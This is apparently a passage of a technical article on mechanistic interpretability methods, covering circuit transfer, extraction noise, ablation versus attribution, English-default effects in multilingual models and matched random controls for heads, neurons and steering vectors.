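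Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one of the largest drops, a Qwen2.5-7B circuit derived from prompts that ask about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. A one-way failure is harder to interpret because one circuit may contain more of a shared mechanism than the other, as with rare and common words. All nine pairs of copying variants transferred in both directions, which agrees with the result from the Pythia models.

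Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts but not the prompts used to find the circuits, so extraction noise could explain some of the smaller failures, though probably not a fall from 0.93 to 0.27. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on prompts from another draw of the same band, average accuracy was 99.0% to 101.7% of its value on the original draw.

Overlap was a poor predictor of which circuits would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both.

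Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges score highly on each one before extracting any circuits. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, this largely separated the two variants without using their labels. The resulting circuits clearly matched the variants in four of the seven cases, whereas random groups showed a boundary in two. For other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. An experimenter could pool French and German prompts and see whether the groups split by language, but would still have to test the circuits for transfer.

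### Repeating the extraction in each language

None of these studies compared languages, so applying their findings to multilingual work is an inference. In a model trained mostly on English, French words are usually rarer than their English equivalents. The circuits extracted for the two languages could therefore look different because of word frequency, or because of noise from extracting each circuit only once, even if the model uses the same mechanism for both.

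Translation also changes the form of the prompt. Wu and colleagues compared agreement circuits for different English sentence templates in GPT-2 Small and found that the circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap. If circuits can differ this much within English, the circuits for an English template and its French translation might differ for reasons unrelated to language.

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Ferrando and Costa-jussà used one extraction per language to compare English and Spanish. This matters less for the number signal found in both languages, because adding the English direction changed Spanish verbs. It matters more for differences between the two circuits, such as the larger contribution of the layer 17 MLP block in Spanish.

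The remedy is to repeat the extraction within each language. Suppose a French and a German circuit overlap by 0.45. If two French circuits overlap by 0.47 and two German ones by 0.46, the language makes almost no difference to which edges the method selects. If circuits within each language overlap by 0.75, something that changes between the French and German prompts affects the selection, but it could be word frequency or the template rather than the language itself. Extracting separate circuits from French prompts with common words and French prompts with rare words would show how much difference frequency alone makes.

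Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples of the prompts. In their experiments the average was 0.561. The copying circuits in all five Pythia models also averaged below 0.8, though they worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. Low overlap is therefore a reason not to identify particular edges as the French circuit, but it doesn't show that the circuit's behaviour is unreliable.

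Part of the noise comes from the scoring method. Wu and colleagues multiply the gradient at each step by the change in an edge's value during that step, whereas EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change. With their method, circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more.

The settings and circuit size should be the same for every language. In one comparison by Méloux and colleagues, two settings of EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. A larger circuit for Hindi than for English would limit their Jaccard index in the same way.

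Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting the circuit at least three times per condition, or five times for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges that most extractions select. The experimenter should then test each French circuit on held-out German prompts and compare it with a German circuit extracted from other German prompts. This comparison accounts for extraction noise because neither circuit comes from the prompts used in the test.

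For their agreement experiment, the group also shuffled the band labels within each round of extraction to test whether circuits did better on their own band. A study of French and German could do the same if each round used translations of the same verbs. Three rounds would allow only 2³ = 8 arrangements of the labels, so even a perfect result would have a one-sided p-value of 1/8. Five rounds would allow 32 arrangements, which would lower the smallest possible p-value to about 0.03.

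## How alignment and bias distort ablation and attribution alike

A circuit can come out the same on every new sample of prompts and still contain the wrong components, because repeating the extraction averages out noise but not systematic errors in the scoring method. A component can score high because its output happens to point in the direction that raises the measure, or because it adds a constant bias regardless of the prompt. Ablating the top-scoring components is a common check on attribution scores, but ablation is subject to both errors too.

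### One quantity, measured twice

Let a be a component's output on the clean prompt, r the value that replaces it, and M the measure. Ablation records the drop M(a) − M(r). The straight-line estimate behind attribution patching gives the same drop as

M(a) − M(r) ≈ g · (a − r)

where g is the readout direction, the gradient of the measure at a. Attribution patching towards the same replacement value computes g · (r − a), which is the same number with the opposite sign.

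Suppose an experimenter ranks heads by attribution score, then ablates the top 20 using the same prompts, measure and replacement value. If the ablation effects match the ranking, the linear approximation behind the scores was good. The match is weak evidence for anything else, because a head that scores highly for an irrelevant reason will also have a large ablation effect. Adding up direct contributions to the logits is not an independent check either. For a component that affects the logits only directly, g is nearly u_A − u_B, so its term in that sum is nearly g · a, the estimated effect of replacing it with zero.

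Disagreement between attribution and ablation can also mislead. If the attribution scores use a corrupted prompt and the ablation uses zeros, their values of r differ, so the results can differ even where the gradient is exact.

The formula also assumes that the experimenter has changed only one component's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes a common mistake that violates this assumption. GPT-2 Small joins the outputs of the 12 heads in a layer and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Zeroing a head-sized slice after this step removes a mixture of all 12 heads' outputs from some of the channels. Huang found this mistake in existing code and compared it with the correct method, which zeroes the slice before the mixing. Across the model's 144 heads, the two methods' scores had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top five heads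 had none in common.

### Three parts of an output

Which errors an ablation makes depends on what the output contains and how much of it the replacement value removes. Take a set of prompts with equal numbers in each language. A component's output on prompt x in language L is then the sum of three parts:

a(x) = c + b_L + s(x)

- The constant part, c, is the component's average output over all the prompts in all the languages.
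- The language offset, b_L, is its average output in language L minus c.
- The prompt-specific part, s(x), is whatever remains.

This split is derived here, not taken from the studies above, and uses only averages. The language offsets average to zero across languages, and the prompt-specific parts average to zero within each language. The constant part and the language offset are both biases because neither changes from one French prompt to another.

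Subtracting each replacement value from a(x) shows which parts count towards the effect.

| Replacement value r | What is left in a − r |
|---|---|
| Zero | c + b_L + s(x) |
| Mean over all languages | b_L + s(x) |
| Mean within language L | s(x) |
| Output on a corrupted prompt x′ in language L | s(x) − s(x′) |
| Output on a prompt x′ in another language K | b_L − b_K + s(x) − s(x′) |

The three heads in the table are invented. Each has only one of these parts, and g is (1, 0). The last three columns give each head's effect on a French prompt.

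| Head | Its output on this prompt | Zero | All-language mean | Within-language mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Constant part (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Language offset (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | Prompt-specific part (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Zero ablation ranks the heads in the order A, B, C. Replacing each head's output with its mean over all languages removes A from the ranking and keeps B above C, while using the within-language mean leaves only C in the ranking. Using the output from a corrupted prompt in the same language also leaves only C, but the size of C's effect depends on what C writes on that prompt. If C writes (−1.5, 0), the effect is 3.

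Attribution gives the same three rankings as ablation when it uses the same replacement values. If those values are zeros, both methods would rank head A first, even though its output carries no information about the prompt.

The right replacement value depends on the claim. In a study of verb agreement, head B is a distraction because it makes the same contribution after "yo" as after "tú", and the within-language mean correctly removes it. In a study of how the model chooses its output language, head B is what the experimenter is looking for, and the within-language mean would hide it. Zero is suitable for testing whether the model needs head A at all, but not whether A responds to the language.

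The all-language mean also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose head B writes (2, 0) on French prompts and (−2, 0) on English ones. With equal numbers of each, the mean is zero and the effect has size 2 in both languages. If 90% of the prompts are English, the mean becomes (−1.6, 0). The effect grows to 3.6 on French prompts and shrinks to 0.4 on English ones, so B appears specific to French. Averaging within each language first, and then across languages, prevents this.

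Setting a head's output to exactly zero also gives later layers input they never received in training, and Huang points out that this may cause part of the damage. The heads that rank highest for one task can also matter for unrelated tasks. In Huang's experiment, the five heads whose zeroing did most to stop GPT-2 Small copying a word were mostly in the first two layers. On new prompts, zeroing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412. The drop on unrelated addition problems was only 0.139 smaller, so about two-thirds of the effect was not specific to copying. In a larger rerun, the difference between the tasks fell to 0.056.

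Large constant parts in the heads' outputs would produce this pattern, but so would early heads that process every prompt in a generally useful way. Replacing the heads' outputs with their means would help separate the two explanations, but Huang did not run that test.

### Large changes with slight alignment

A dot product is the product of two lengths and a cosine, so the first-order effect is

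g · (a − r) = |g| × |a − r| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change in the output and the readout direction. In a standard transformer, heads in the same layer share the same g at a given position, because their outputs add into the same residual stream. Their ranking therefore depends only on how much each output changes and how well that change aligns with g.

Suppose g has length 1, and the output of the head that determines which of two verb endings the model uses changes by 1.5, exactly along g, so its effect is 1.5. The output of another head in the layer changes by 20, but the change has a cosine of only 0.1 with g, an angle of about 84 degrees. This second head has an effect of 2 and ranks higher, even though 99% of the squared length of its change lies in directions that don't affect the measure to first order.

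Alignment this slight can easily arise by chance. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. An unrelated change of length 100 would therefore typically move the measure by about 1.6.

If the unrelated change points in a different direction on each prompt, these accidental effects tend to cancel in the average. But the effect of a constant part keeps the same sign as long as the readout direction is similar across prompts, which is likely when the measure always compares a French word with an English one. Alignment and bias are therefore worse together than separately, and adding more prompts won't remove the error. Mean replacement removes the constant part but leaves any accidental alignment in the rest of the output.

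### When alignment is the component's job

To make "grand" more likely than "large", a late head or MLP block must change the residual stream along the readout direction. A test that penalized every component aligned with that direction would discard this step of the mechanism.

Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, makes a similar argument about sparse autoencoder features, calling alignment "a sensitivity, not a confound". He measures how unevenly a feature's direction would change the logits if it reached them directly, rather than its cosine with one task's readout direction. Features that score high on this measure tend to have larger ablation effects. One of them, which simply promotes the letter "k", had 12 times the effect of the next most powerful feature.

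Such trivial features were rare, however: roughly the 20 most aligned of 16,384. A random sample of 240 features is unlikely to contain many of them. In samples of that size, about 90% of the 20 most aligned features were related to words. Noël concludes that correcting for alignment in a typical sample would remove real signal, and recommends reporting the effect with and without the correction.

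A different intervention would not solve the problem for these features, because switching a feature off, swapping in its activation from another prompt and clamping it to a chosen value all move the residual stream along the same direction, by different amounts. But a head's output can change in many directions, so a better replacement value can alter the change's cosine with g as well as its length. In the three-head example all the vectors lie along g, but in a real head the constant part could be closely aligned with g while the prompt-specific part is not.

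High alignment supports the claim that a head pushes the output towards French. It does not rule out that the head also determines the output language, but showing this requires varying the cues separately and examining earlier layers.

### How an English default affects the test

The most important bias in a multilingual model may be spread across several components. As a hypothetical example, suppose we measure the logit of the French answer minus that of the English answer. A group of language heads adds 5 to this difference on French prompts and subtracts 5 on English ones, while the rest of the model always subtracts 3.

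| Prompt | Rest of the model | Language heads | Total | Total with the heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −3 | +5 | +2 | −3 |
| English | −3 | −5 | −8 | −3 |

The constant −3 is a default bias towards English. Zeroing the heads changes the measure by 5 points in both languages, but only the French answer switches. Counting switched answers would therefore make the heads look specific to French.

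*Neural FOXP2* (2026) offers evidence of such a default without intervening on the model. It compares the probability of English tokens with that of target-language tokens over the first three tokens of an answer. On average, English had the advantage over Hindi, Spanish, French and German. The size of this advantage depends on which tokens are assigned to each language, and the paper assigns them by rules of thumb about scripts, vocabulary and token numbers.

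An ablation can test for a default more directly, but only if it removes the signal for one language without adding a signal for English. Replacing a French output with the English mean subtracts b_French but also adds b_English, so the answer could switch to English even in a model with no default.

### Removing one axis

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) removes a language signal from two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each layer, it uses 20,000 pairs of translated sentences to look for the single direction in the residual stream that best separates English from Chinese. The ablation sets a state's coordinate along this direction to its average over both languages and leaves everything else unchanged. In the terms used above, this is an all-language mean applied along one direction.

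On Chinese prompts, Qwen normally wrote 89% of its characters in Chinese. Ablating the axis in the last layer reduced this to 17.6%, and the text shifted strongly towards English. In Llama, the same intervention lowered the share from 93.4% to 26%. Srivastav concludes that English is the models' default and suggests that English-heavy training biases their output vectors towards it.

This comparison needs a reverse control, in which the experimenter ablates the axis on English prompts and checks that the output stays in English. Srivastav doesn't report one, but he ran a similar test by steering English prompts towards Chinese, adding a multiple of the average distance between the two languages. Adding half that distance should move an English prompt near the midpoint, where the ablation also puts a Chinese prompt. In Qwen's last layer, this produced 98.1% Chinese characters.

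Moving the state to roughly the midpoint thus switched Chinese to English and English to Chinese. If English were the default along this axis, the midpoint should have produced English both times. The comparison is only approximate, because the averages come from United Nations documents rather than the test prompts, and because steering shifts the coordinate while ablation fixes it. The last layer is also very sensitive, and Srivastav warns that steering there often makes the text degenerate into repetition. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the ablation as proof of an English default.

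Srivastav's steering results from earlier layers fit the idea of a default language better. Steering Qwen from Chinese to English worked smoothly across the middle layers, but steering it from English to Chinese failed in the early layers and again around layer 12. Ablating the axis was also less effective for Spanish, which the models often still produced afterwards. He takes this to mean that the models store the output language in more than one direction.

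### Copying a state from an English run

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for the layer at which Gemma-3-4B defaults to English. They chose texts that the model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the residual stream at the last prompt token from the successful run into the failing run.

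To find out what the copied state contributed, they compared four versions of it:

- the state from the successful translation of the same text;
- the state from the translation of a different text;
- the average state over all the successful translations;
- the difference between the average successful state and the average failing state, added to the failing run's own state.

Between layers 15 and 16, all four began to switch the output to English, with almost equal success. The output's text overlap with the correct English translation rose by 28 to 32 points on a 100-point scale. Which text a state came from made no measurable difference until layer 17, where the matching state began to do better than one from another text.

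Under the three-part split, an average state contains no prompt-specific part, so the switch at layer 16 can't depend on one. Subtracting one average from another also cancels the constant part, leaving only what differs systematically between the two sets of runs. That difference includes the target language, but it can also include the source language and whatever distinguishes good translations from bad ones.

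When the successful run translated into English, copying the matching state, the average state or the difference put 76% to 97% of outputs into English. Qian and Scherrer then tried to reproduce the switch with sparse autoencoder features by removing those associated with the failing run's language, adding those associated with English, or doing both. English outputs stayed at 0% to 5%, the same as without intervention, even when they made the added features four times stronger.

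The features probably failed because the direction that switches the language is spread over many of them. At layer 15, the top 50 features could reproduce only 48% of it, and 100 features only 54%. An attribution graph built from a few labelled features could therefore miss a language signal that a simple average captures. The sparse test also failed in Qwen3.5-9B, where the autoencoder reconstructed the states poorly. In Llama-3.1-8B, reconstruction was too poor to run the test.

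These patches insert a state from an English run, so the 76% to 97% alone doesn't show that the model defaults to English. The case for a default depends more on timing. Switches to English or German began around layers 15 to 17, while switches to most other languages began around layers 22 to 24 and affected fewer outputs, peaking at 44% from Khmer to Chinese and 12% from Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, to Swedish. Because switches to German also began early, Qian and Scherrer describe the default as favouring English and other well-resourced languages in the Latin script.

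They also applied the model's final output step to the middle layers, which requires no intervention. When Gemma was translating from English into Nynorsk, the probability of common English function words rose from 1.2% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. This looks like an English answer that later layers suppress, though some of the rise could come from the English source sentence rather than from a default to English. Repeating the test with a Chinese source would help separate the two.

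### Removing a signal or inserting English

Gandikota and colleagues tested both English averages and zeroing on the same 16 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, so their study is the most informative of the three. On coloured shapes, the English averages switched every answer to English, while zeroing did so in 62.7% of runs overall and in none of the Chinese runs.

The gap was larger on a harder task, in which the model named one of 16 drawn objects. The English averages again produced English in 100% of runs, but zeroing did so in 23.7%. A study that used only English averages would have greatly exaggerated the model's default to English.

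In another test, the group set the outputs of the most important late MLP blocks to their mean over prompts in all the languages, and German and French answers switched to English. Provided the languages have equal weight, their offsets average to zero, so the mean inserts no preference for English and the English must have come from elsewhere in the model.

One possible source is the set of heads that read the image. When the group decoded the combined output of these heads into words, the top word was the English name of the shape for every German question and 84.2% of French ones, and the Chinese name for the remaining French questions. The concept therefore seems to arrive in a form closer to English or Chinese words than to German or French ones, and the language heads and late MLP blocks then convert it into the language of the question. This supports an English default for German and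 French questions in this model, but not for Chinese ones.

The output doesn't always fall back to English in text-only models either. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) looked at neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that respond to Hindi in its own script but not to Hindi written in Latin letters. When the experimenters replaced these neurons' activations with averages from the other language, many Hindi texts continued in fluent English, but some switched to Bengali.

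The switch also distorted perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. Perplexity fell after the intervention because the model had switched from Hindi to a language it predicts more easily. A measure that doesn't check the output language can therefore record the loss of Hindi as an improvement.

### Where ablation and attribution part ways

Ablation and attribution agree only as far as the straight line holds, because only ablation runs the later layers again.

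Suppose a head writes 4 along the readout direction. A backup head writes nothing while the first head's output stays above 2, but writes 3 when that output falls to zero. Attribution with a zero baseline predicts that ablating the first head will lower the measure by 4. Actually ablating it lowers the measure by only 1, because the backup head adds 3.

Saturation has the opposite effect. If a later MLP block passed on the head's output only up to 3, a small change to an output of 4 would make no difference, so the gradient and the attribution score would both be 0. Ablation would take the output from 4 to 0 and lower the measure by 3.

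| Response of later components | Predicted drop for 4 → 0 | Actual drop for 4 → 0 | Predicted drop for 4 → 3.5 | Actual drop for 4 → 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup head starts below 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Later block limits the signal to 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods agree again when the replacement value is close to the original output. A within-language mean will often be closer to that output than zero is, so using it may bring the two methods into agreement without making either a better test of the claim. Second-order corrections can reduce the disagreement when the curve is smooth, but both examples have zero curvature at the starting point of 4, so a one-step correction would change nothing.

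Chinese in Qwen3-VL-8B is a real case of compensation between two routes. When Gandikota and colleagues set the residual stream at layer 8 to its English average, no Chinese answers switched to English, but 89% switched when they also zeroed the 16 language heads. The second route therefore starts from an early trace of the conversation's language. They found a weaker version of this route for French and none for German.

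They didn't compute attribution scores for these heads, so we don't know how much a gradient-based estimate would have differed from the ablation result. A switching rate of 0% also doesn't mean that the heads have no effect, because zeroing them could reduce the preference for Chinese by several logits without making English the top answer. A gradient could reflect this reduction even if no answers switched. A fair comparison of the two methods therefore requires the same measure as well as the same replacement value. If attribution then predicts a much larger drop than ablation produces, the experimenter can look for a backup route by ablating the component together with others.

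## Comparing the circuit with matched random controls

A matched control is a set of other components whose outputs match the circuit's in size or alignment. Running the same intervention on them shows how much of the circuit's effect comes merely from these properties. If intervening on random heads with equally large outputs does as much damage as intervening on the supposed French heads, size alone could explain the result.

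Controls differ in how much they equalize. The table lists them from the loosest to the strictest.

| What the control equalizes | What could still explain a larger effect from the candidates |
|---|---|
| Number of components | The candidates' type or layer |
| Number, type and layer | Larger changes in the candidates' outputs |
| Size of the change | Directions to which the whole model is more sensitive |
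| Effect on unrelated text | Closer alignment with the readout direction |
| Alignment with the readout direction | The way later components respond |

In the earlier example, a head's output changes by 20, at a cosine of 0.1 with a readout direction of length 1, so its effect is 2. If a typical head in the same layer changes by only 1, at a chance cosine of 0.016, its effect is 0.016, and the candidate looks 125 times as important. A control head that changes by 20 at the same chance cosine has an effect of 0.32, which cuts the ratio to about 6. If the control's cosine is also 0.1, the two effects are equal.

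### Equal count

For a count-matched control, the experimenter randomly draws as many components from outside the circuit as there are in it, applies the same intervention, and repeats this with new draws to see how much the effect varies. Huang did this for the five copying heads in GPT-2 Small. Zeroing the copying heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412. Zeroing random sets of five heads lowered it by 0.029 on average, and none of the 1,000 sets had as large an effect as the copying heads.

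This comparison rules out the possibility that zeroing any five heads would have the same effect. The random components should at least be of the same type as those in the circuit, since an MLP block has far more parameters than a head. Li and Subramani use a control matched on capacity. But even heads in the same layer can differ greatly in how much an intervention changes their outputs.

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) compares the effects of two attention heads in Qwen3-4B, one of them a control. Huang and Liu asked the model for a number between 1 and 30, a question with 30 valid answers. Raising the activation of one neuron just before the answer changed it from 17 to 15. Since the first digit was still 1, they traced the effect on the second digit by replacing the outputs of attention heads in layer 33 with outputs from a run in which they had partly undone the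 edit. Replacing the output of head 26 changed the log-odds of "7" over "5" by 0.153 and restored the answer 17, while replacing the output of head 0, the control, changed them by less than 0.0001.

Although head 26 seems to matter 2,000 times as much as head 0, head 0's output changed only about 4.4% as far. Huang and Liu therefore leave open whether head 26 would stand out from heads whose outputs changed equally far.

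If effects grew in proportion to the size of the change, making head 0's change 23 times larger would give an effect of about 0.0017, only 1% of head 26's. The size of the change is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two heads' effects. This estimate is rough because later layers don't always respond in proportion, and head 0 is only one control.

### Equal count, type and layer

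Random ablations do more damage in some layers than in others, so a control should have the same number of heads in each layer as the circuit. For Huang's copying heads, matching by layer raised the average effect of ablating random heads from 0.029 to 0.051. Ablating these candidate heads still did more damage than ablating any of the 1,000 random sets.

Random controls need to match the circuit's number of heads in each layer, not just its span of layers. *Inherited Heads* (2026), a study of how audio language models track speakers, compares the two kinds of control. It reports that in one model, both draws matched only on span scored higher than eight of the ten draws matched on heads per layer, so the looser control would have given a different baseline.

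Matching by layer works poorly when the circuit is in layer 0. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that in some models with about a billion parameters, removing any five heads from that layer is destructive, so a real circuit there may not stand out from the control. If the control heads came from other layers, the circuit could look important only because it is in layer 0. It is better to test a part of the proposed mechanism outside layer 0, and the paper relies on such a test for two of its models.

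That study also shows why a ratio is a bad summary of the comparison. In one case, ten random draws changed accuracy by an average of −0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5.1, and the paper reports that the candidates' effect was 34 times as large. If the random average had been −0.1, the ratio would have been 170 for the same candidates. The difference between the candidates and the controls, reported with the spread of the controls, is more informative.

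An experimenter can match control heads to candidate heads on properties besides layer. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) measures how much attention each head of Qwen3-VL-8B pays to images in unrelated prompts, divides the heads into five groups by that amount, and replaces each candidate with a random head from the same layer and group. A multilingual study could match heads on their attention to the words "in French" or to a pronoun. The comparison would show whether attending to the cue is enough to produce the effect.

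Matching on more properties doesn't always produce a control that is harder to outperform. One set of 100 heads in that study outperformed all 20 attention-matched draws but not all 20 draws matched only by layer. With only 20 draws of each kind, a single unusual draw can determine whether the set outperforms all of them.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested a group of copying heads in a 160-million-parameter model against 200 control sets matched by layer and several observable features. The group's effect was 1.092, while the controls ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. In a separately trained model of the same size, the gap was much narrower, and the group didn't clearly exceed the strongest controls. A result from one model may therefore not hold even for another training run.

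Candidate heads must also be compared with random heads on the quantity that the claim is about. Huang's heads damaged copying far more than random heads did, but the difference between their damage to copying and to addition was not unusual. It was 0.139, within the middle 90% of random sets (−0.130 to 0.163), so this test gives little reason to call them copying heads. Similarly, a "French head" should be compared with random heads both on its effect on French and on how much that effect exceeds its effect on other languages.

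### Equal size of change

The relevant size is the length of the change an intervention makes to the residual stream. For a head, this is the length of a − r, where a is the head's original output and r is its replacement. The experimenter can choose control heads with a similar length, or rescale a control's change to match.

Matching controls on other measures of size can be misleading. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tested a head in layer 26 of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Ablating it did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with similar activation norms, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads whose output matrices had similar norms. Most of the extra damage in the first comparison could therefore come from how strongly the output matrix scales whatever the head computes.

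An MLP neuron adds its activation, multiplied by a fixed vector of output weights, to the residual stream. Huang and Liu first compared their neuron with 100 random neurons whose output vectors had the same length. Zeroing any of these raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.003. But a neuron with an activation near zero adds almost nothing even if its output vector is long, so zeroing it has almost no effect.

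They later fixed this by choosing the control's dose as

control dose = candidate dose × |w_candidate| / |w_control|

where the dose is the amount added to the activation and w is the neuron's output vector. Both edits then change the residual stream by the same length. Across 12 prompts, the candidate moved the log-odds of 17 over 23 by 0.636 on average, compared with 0.060 for a control neuron in the same layer.

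Even this control had an effect. Huang and Liu had predicted the sign of the candidate's effect at each dose, and the control's effect had the predicted sign in 20 of 36 cases. When they compared 17 with 15 instead, the control's effect was opposite to the candidate's. A single control neuron can have a consistent effect of its own, so a study needs many control neurons.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) provides a multilingual version of the size-matched control. It looks for neurons whose activations in one language barely overlap with their activations in six others. To ablate a French neuron, it replaces the neuron's activation on French text with its average over the other languages. The selection favours neurons with a large gap between these two values, so ablation changes their activations by a large amount. The damage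 to French might simply reflect the size of that change.

To test this, the researchers measured the distance for each selected neuron in units of that neuron's standard deviation. The average distance was 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations, depending on the language. They then drew random neurons from outside every selected group, matching the number of selected neurons in each layer. They shifted each random neuron from its average in the target language by the same number of standard deviations and in the same direction. They repeated this with three random seeds.

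The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text, averaged over seven languages. Damage is the rise in the model's loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text.

| Neurons shifted | Damage to the target language | Damage to the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for the target language | 1.198 | 0.006 |
| Random, equal shift | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The random neurons did about 1% as much damage as the selected ones, and they harmed all the languages equally. The gap was smallest for Chinese, where the selected neurons also had almost no effect (0.009). The method assigns most Chinese neurons to a group shared with Japanese, leaving only 27 classified as purely Chinese. In SmolLM3-3B, the average damage was 1.395 for the selected neurons and 0.010 for the random ones.

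The researchers also halved the random neurons' shift, which lowered the damage from 0.013 to 0.006. A proportional response would produce the same pattern, so this result does not support their claim that it rules out an explanation based on dose. A better argument against that explanation is that, at this rate, random neurons would need a shift about 90 times as large to do as much damage as the selected ones.

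The control matches the number of standard deviations by which each neuron's activation changes, but not the size of the resulting change in the residual stream. For the same number of standard deviations, a neuron with a wider range of activations or a longer output vector produces a larger change. In these models, a second signal also multiplies each neuron's activation before the model writes the result to the residual stream. The selected neurons could have a larger effect on the residual stream than the random controls because of any of these factors.

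The control also matches neurons individually, but the damage comes from the whole set. The study selected 780 French neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. If each changed the residual stream by one unit in the same direction, the total change would be 780 units, whereas 780 one-unit changes in random directions would typically add up to about 28. French neurons may work precisely by acting in the same direction, but the experimenter can't tell whether the direction of their combined change matters without a control set that produces a combined change of the same size.

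### Equal effect on unrelated text

Two changes of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and barely to others. A stricter control therefore equalizes the disruption. The experimenter uses KL divergence to measure how far each intervention moves the model's predictions on unrelated text, then adjusts the intervention's strength until the divergences match.

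*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used this approach to test steering vectors, which are added to a model's residual stream to change its behaviour. Its main test was of a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' false claims. Such a vector is the average difference in the residual stream between paired examples with and without the behaviour.

They multiplied each vector by a constant c, chosen so that the average KL divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. They never used the behaviour itself to choose c. For small changes, the divergence κ and the effect on the behaviour are approximately

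κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

effect ≈ √(2κ) × (v · g) / √(vᵀFv)

where v is the direction of the vector, g is the readout direction, and F is a matrix that describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to a change in each direction. Fixing κ equalizes the total disruption and leaves v free to align with g or not. Fixing the length of the vector instead would let vᵀFv vary, so one control could be far more disruptive than another.

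Luo and colleagues compared the real vector with 960 random ones at this level of disruption, 320 from each of three families:

- Isotropic vectors point in any direction with equal probability.
- Subspace vectors point in a random direction within the eight dimensions where the model's activations vary most.
- Sign-randomized vectors come from the original pairs, but with the difference for each pair reversed at random before averaging.

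The real vector shifted the preference between two answers by 4.23 logits. The p-values in the table are corrected for multiple tests, and a pass required a value below 0.01.

| Family | Standard deviation of the cosine with the real vector | 95th percentile of the effect | Vectors that beat the real one | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | .014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | .009 |
| Subspace | .338 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | .009 |
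| Sign-randomized | .577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | .016 |

The real vector beat the isotropic and subspace families on average effect, but it did not beat the sign-randomized family. It was also required to beat the controls on the items where it worked worst, but it beat none of the three families there. On a few of the 128 test items, it moved the preference the wrong way by 1.5 logits or more.

Isotropic vectors had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real effect. Opposite directions are equally likely in this family, so effects proportional to alignment should cancel in the average. Most of the 1.12 must therefore come from the nonlinear response of later layers, so disruption alone pushed this measure in one direction. In a multilingual model, random disruption of a French prompt could likewise push the answer towards English, and an experimenter without this kind of control might attribute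 this to the French circuit.

### Random vectors that resemble the real one

Vectors built by reversing pairs at random often still point in a similar direction to the real vector, even though the reversals should remove whatever distinguishes the behaviour from its opposite. A quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that outperformed it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Across all these vectors, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94.

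Suppose, for example, that three pairs all give the same difference, d. If shuffling reverses the third pair, the average becomes (d + d − d)/3, or d/3. This vector is shorter than the original average but points in the same direction, so increasing c to match the required KL divergence restores its strength.

Using more pairs doesn't help, because random signs shrink the part along the real vector and the rest at about the same rate. Luo and colleagues predict the spread of the cosines from how much of each pair's difference lies along the average difference:

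A = (root mean square of dᵢ · u) / (root mean square of |dᵢ|)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the direction of their average. For the vector in the main test, A was .606 and the measured spread was .577. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, A correlated with the simulated spread at .979. Computing it takes only the stored activations, with no further runs of the model.

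The randomization test is still valid despite this retained alignment. The test assumes that, if the behaviour made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to point either way. Under that assumption, the real vector is one of many equally likely versions, and its rank among them gives a correct p-value, however similar the versions are.

The alignment does limit which explanations the test can distinguish. If every pair gave the same difference, about half of the sign-randomized vectors would be copies of the real one once rescaled, so the real vector could never pass, even if it worked perfectly. A vector that fails against this family therefore didn't clearly beat others that often point much the same way, but it may still have a specific effect.

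*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested similar steering vectors at 109 settings against three kinds of control, which were matched on length, built from shuffled labels, or matched on KL divergence. The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124, while all three kinds of control averaged close to zero. But a set of controls would also average about zero if half its vectors pointed along the real one and half pointed the opposite way. Reporting the distribution of cosines between the control and real vectors would show whether this was the case.

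### The English-to-French test

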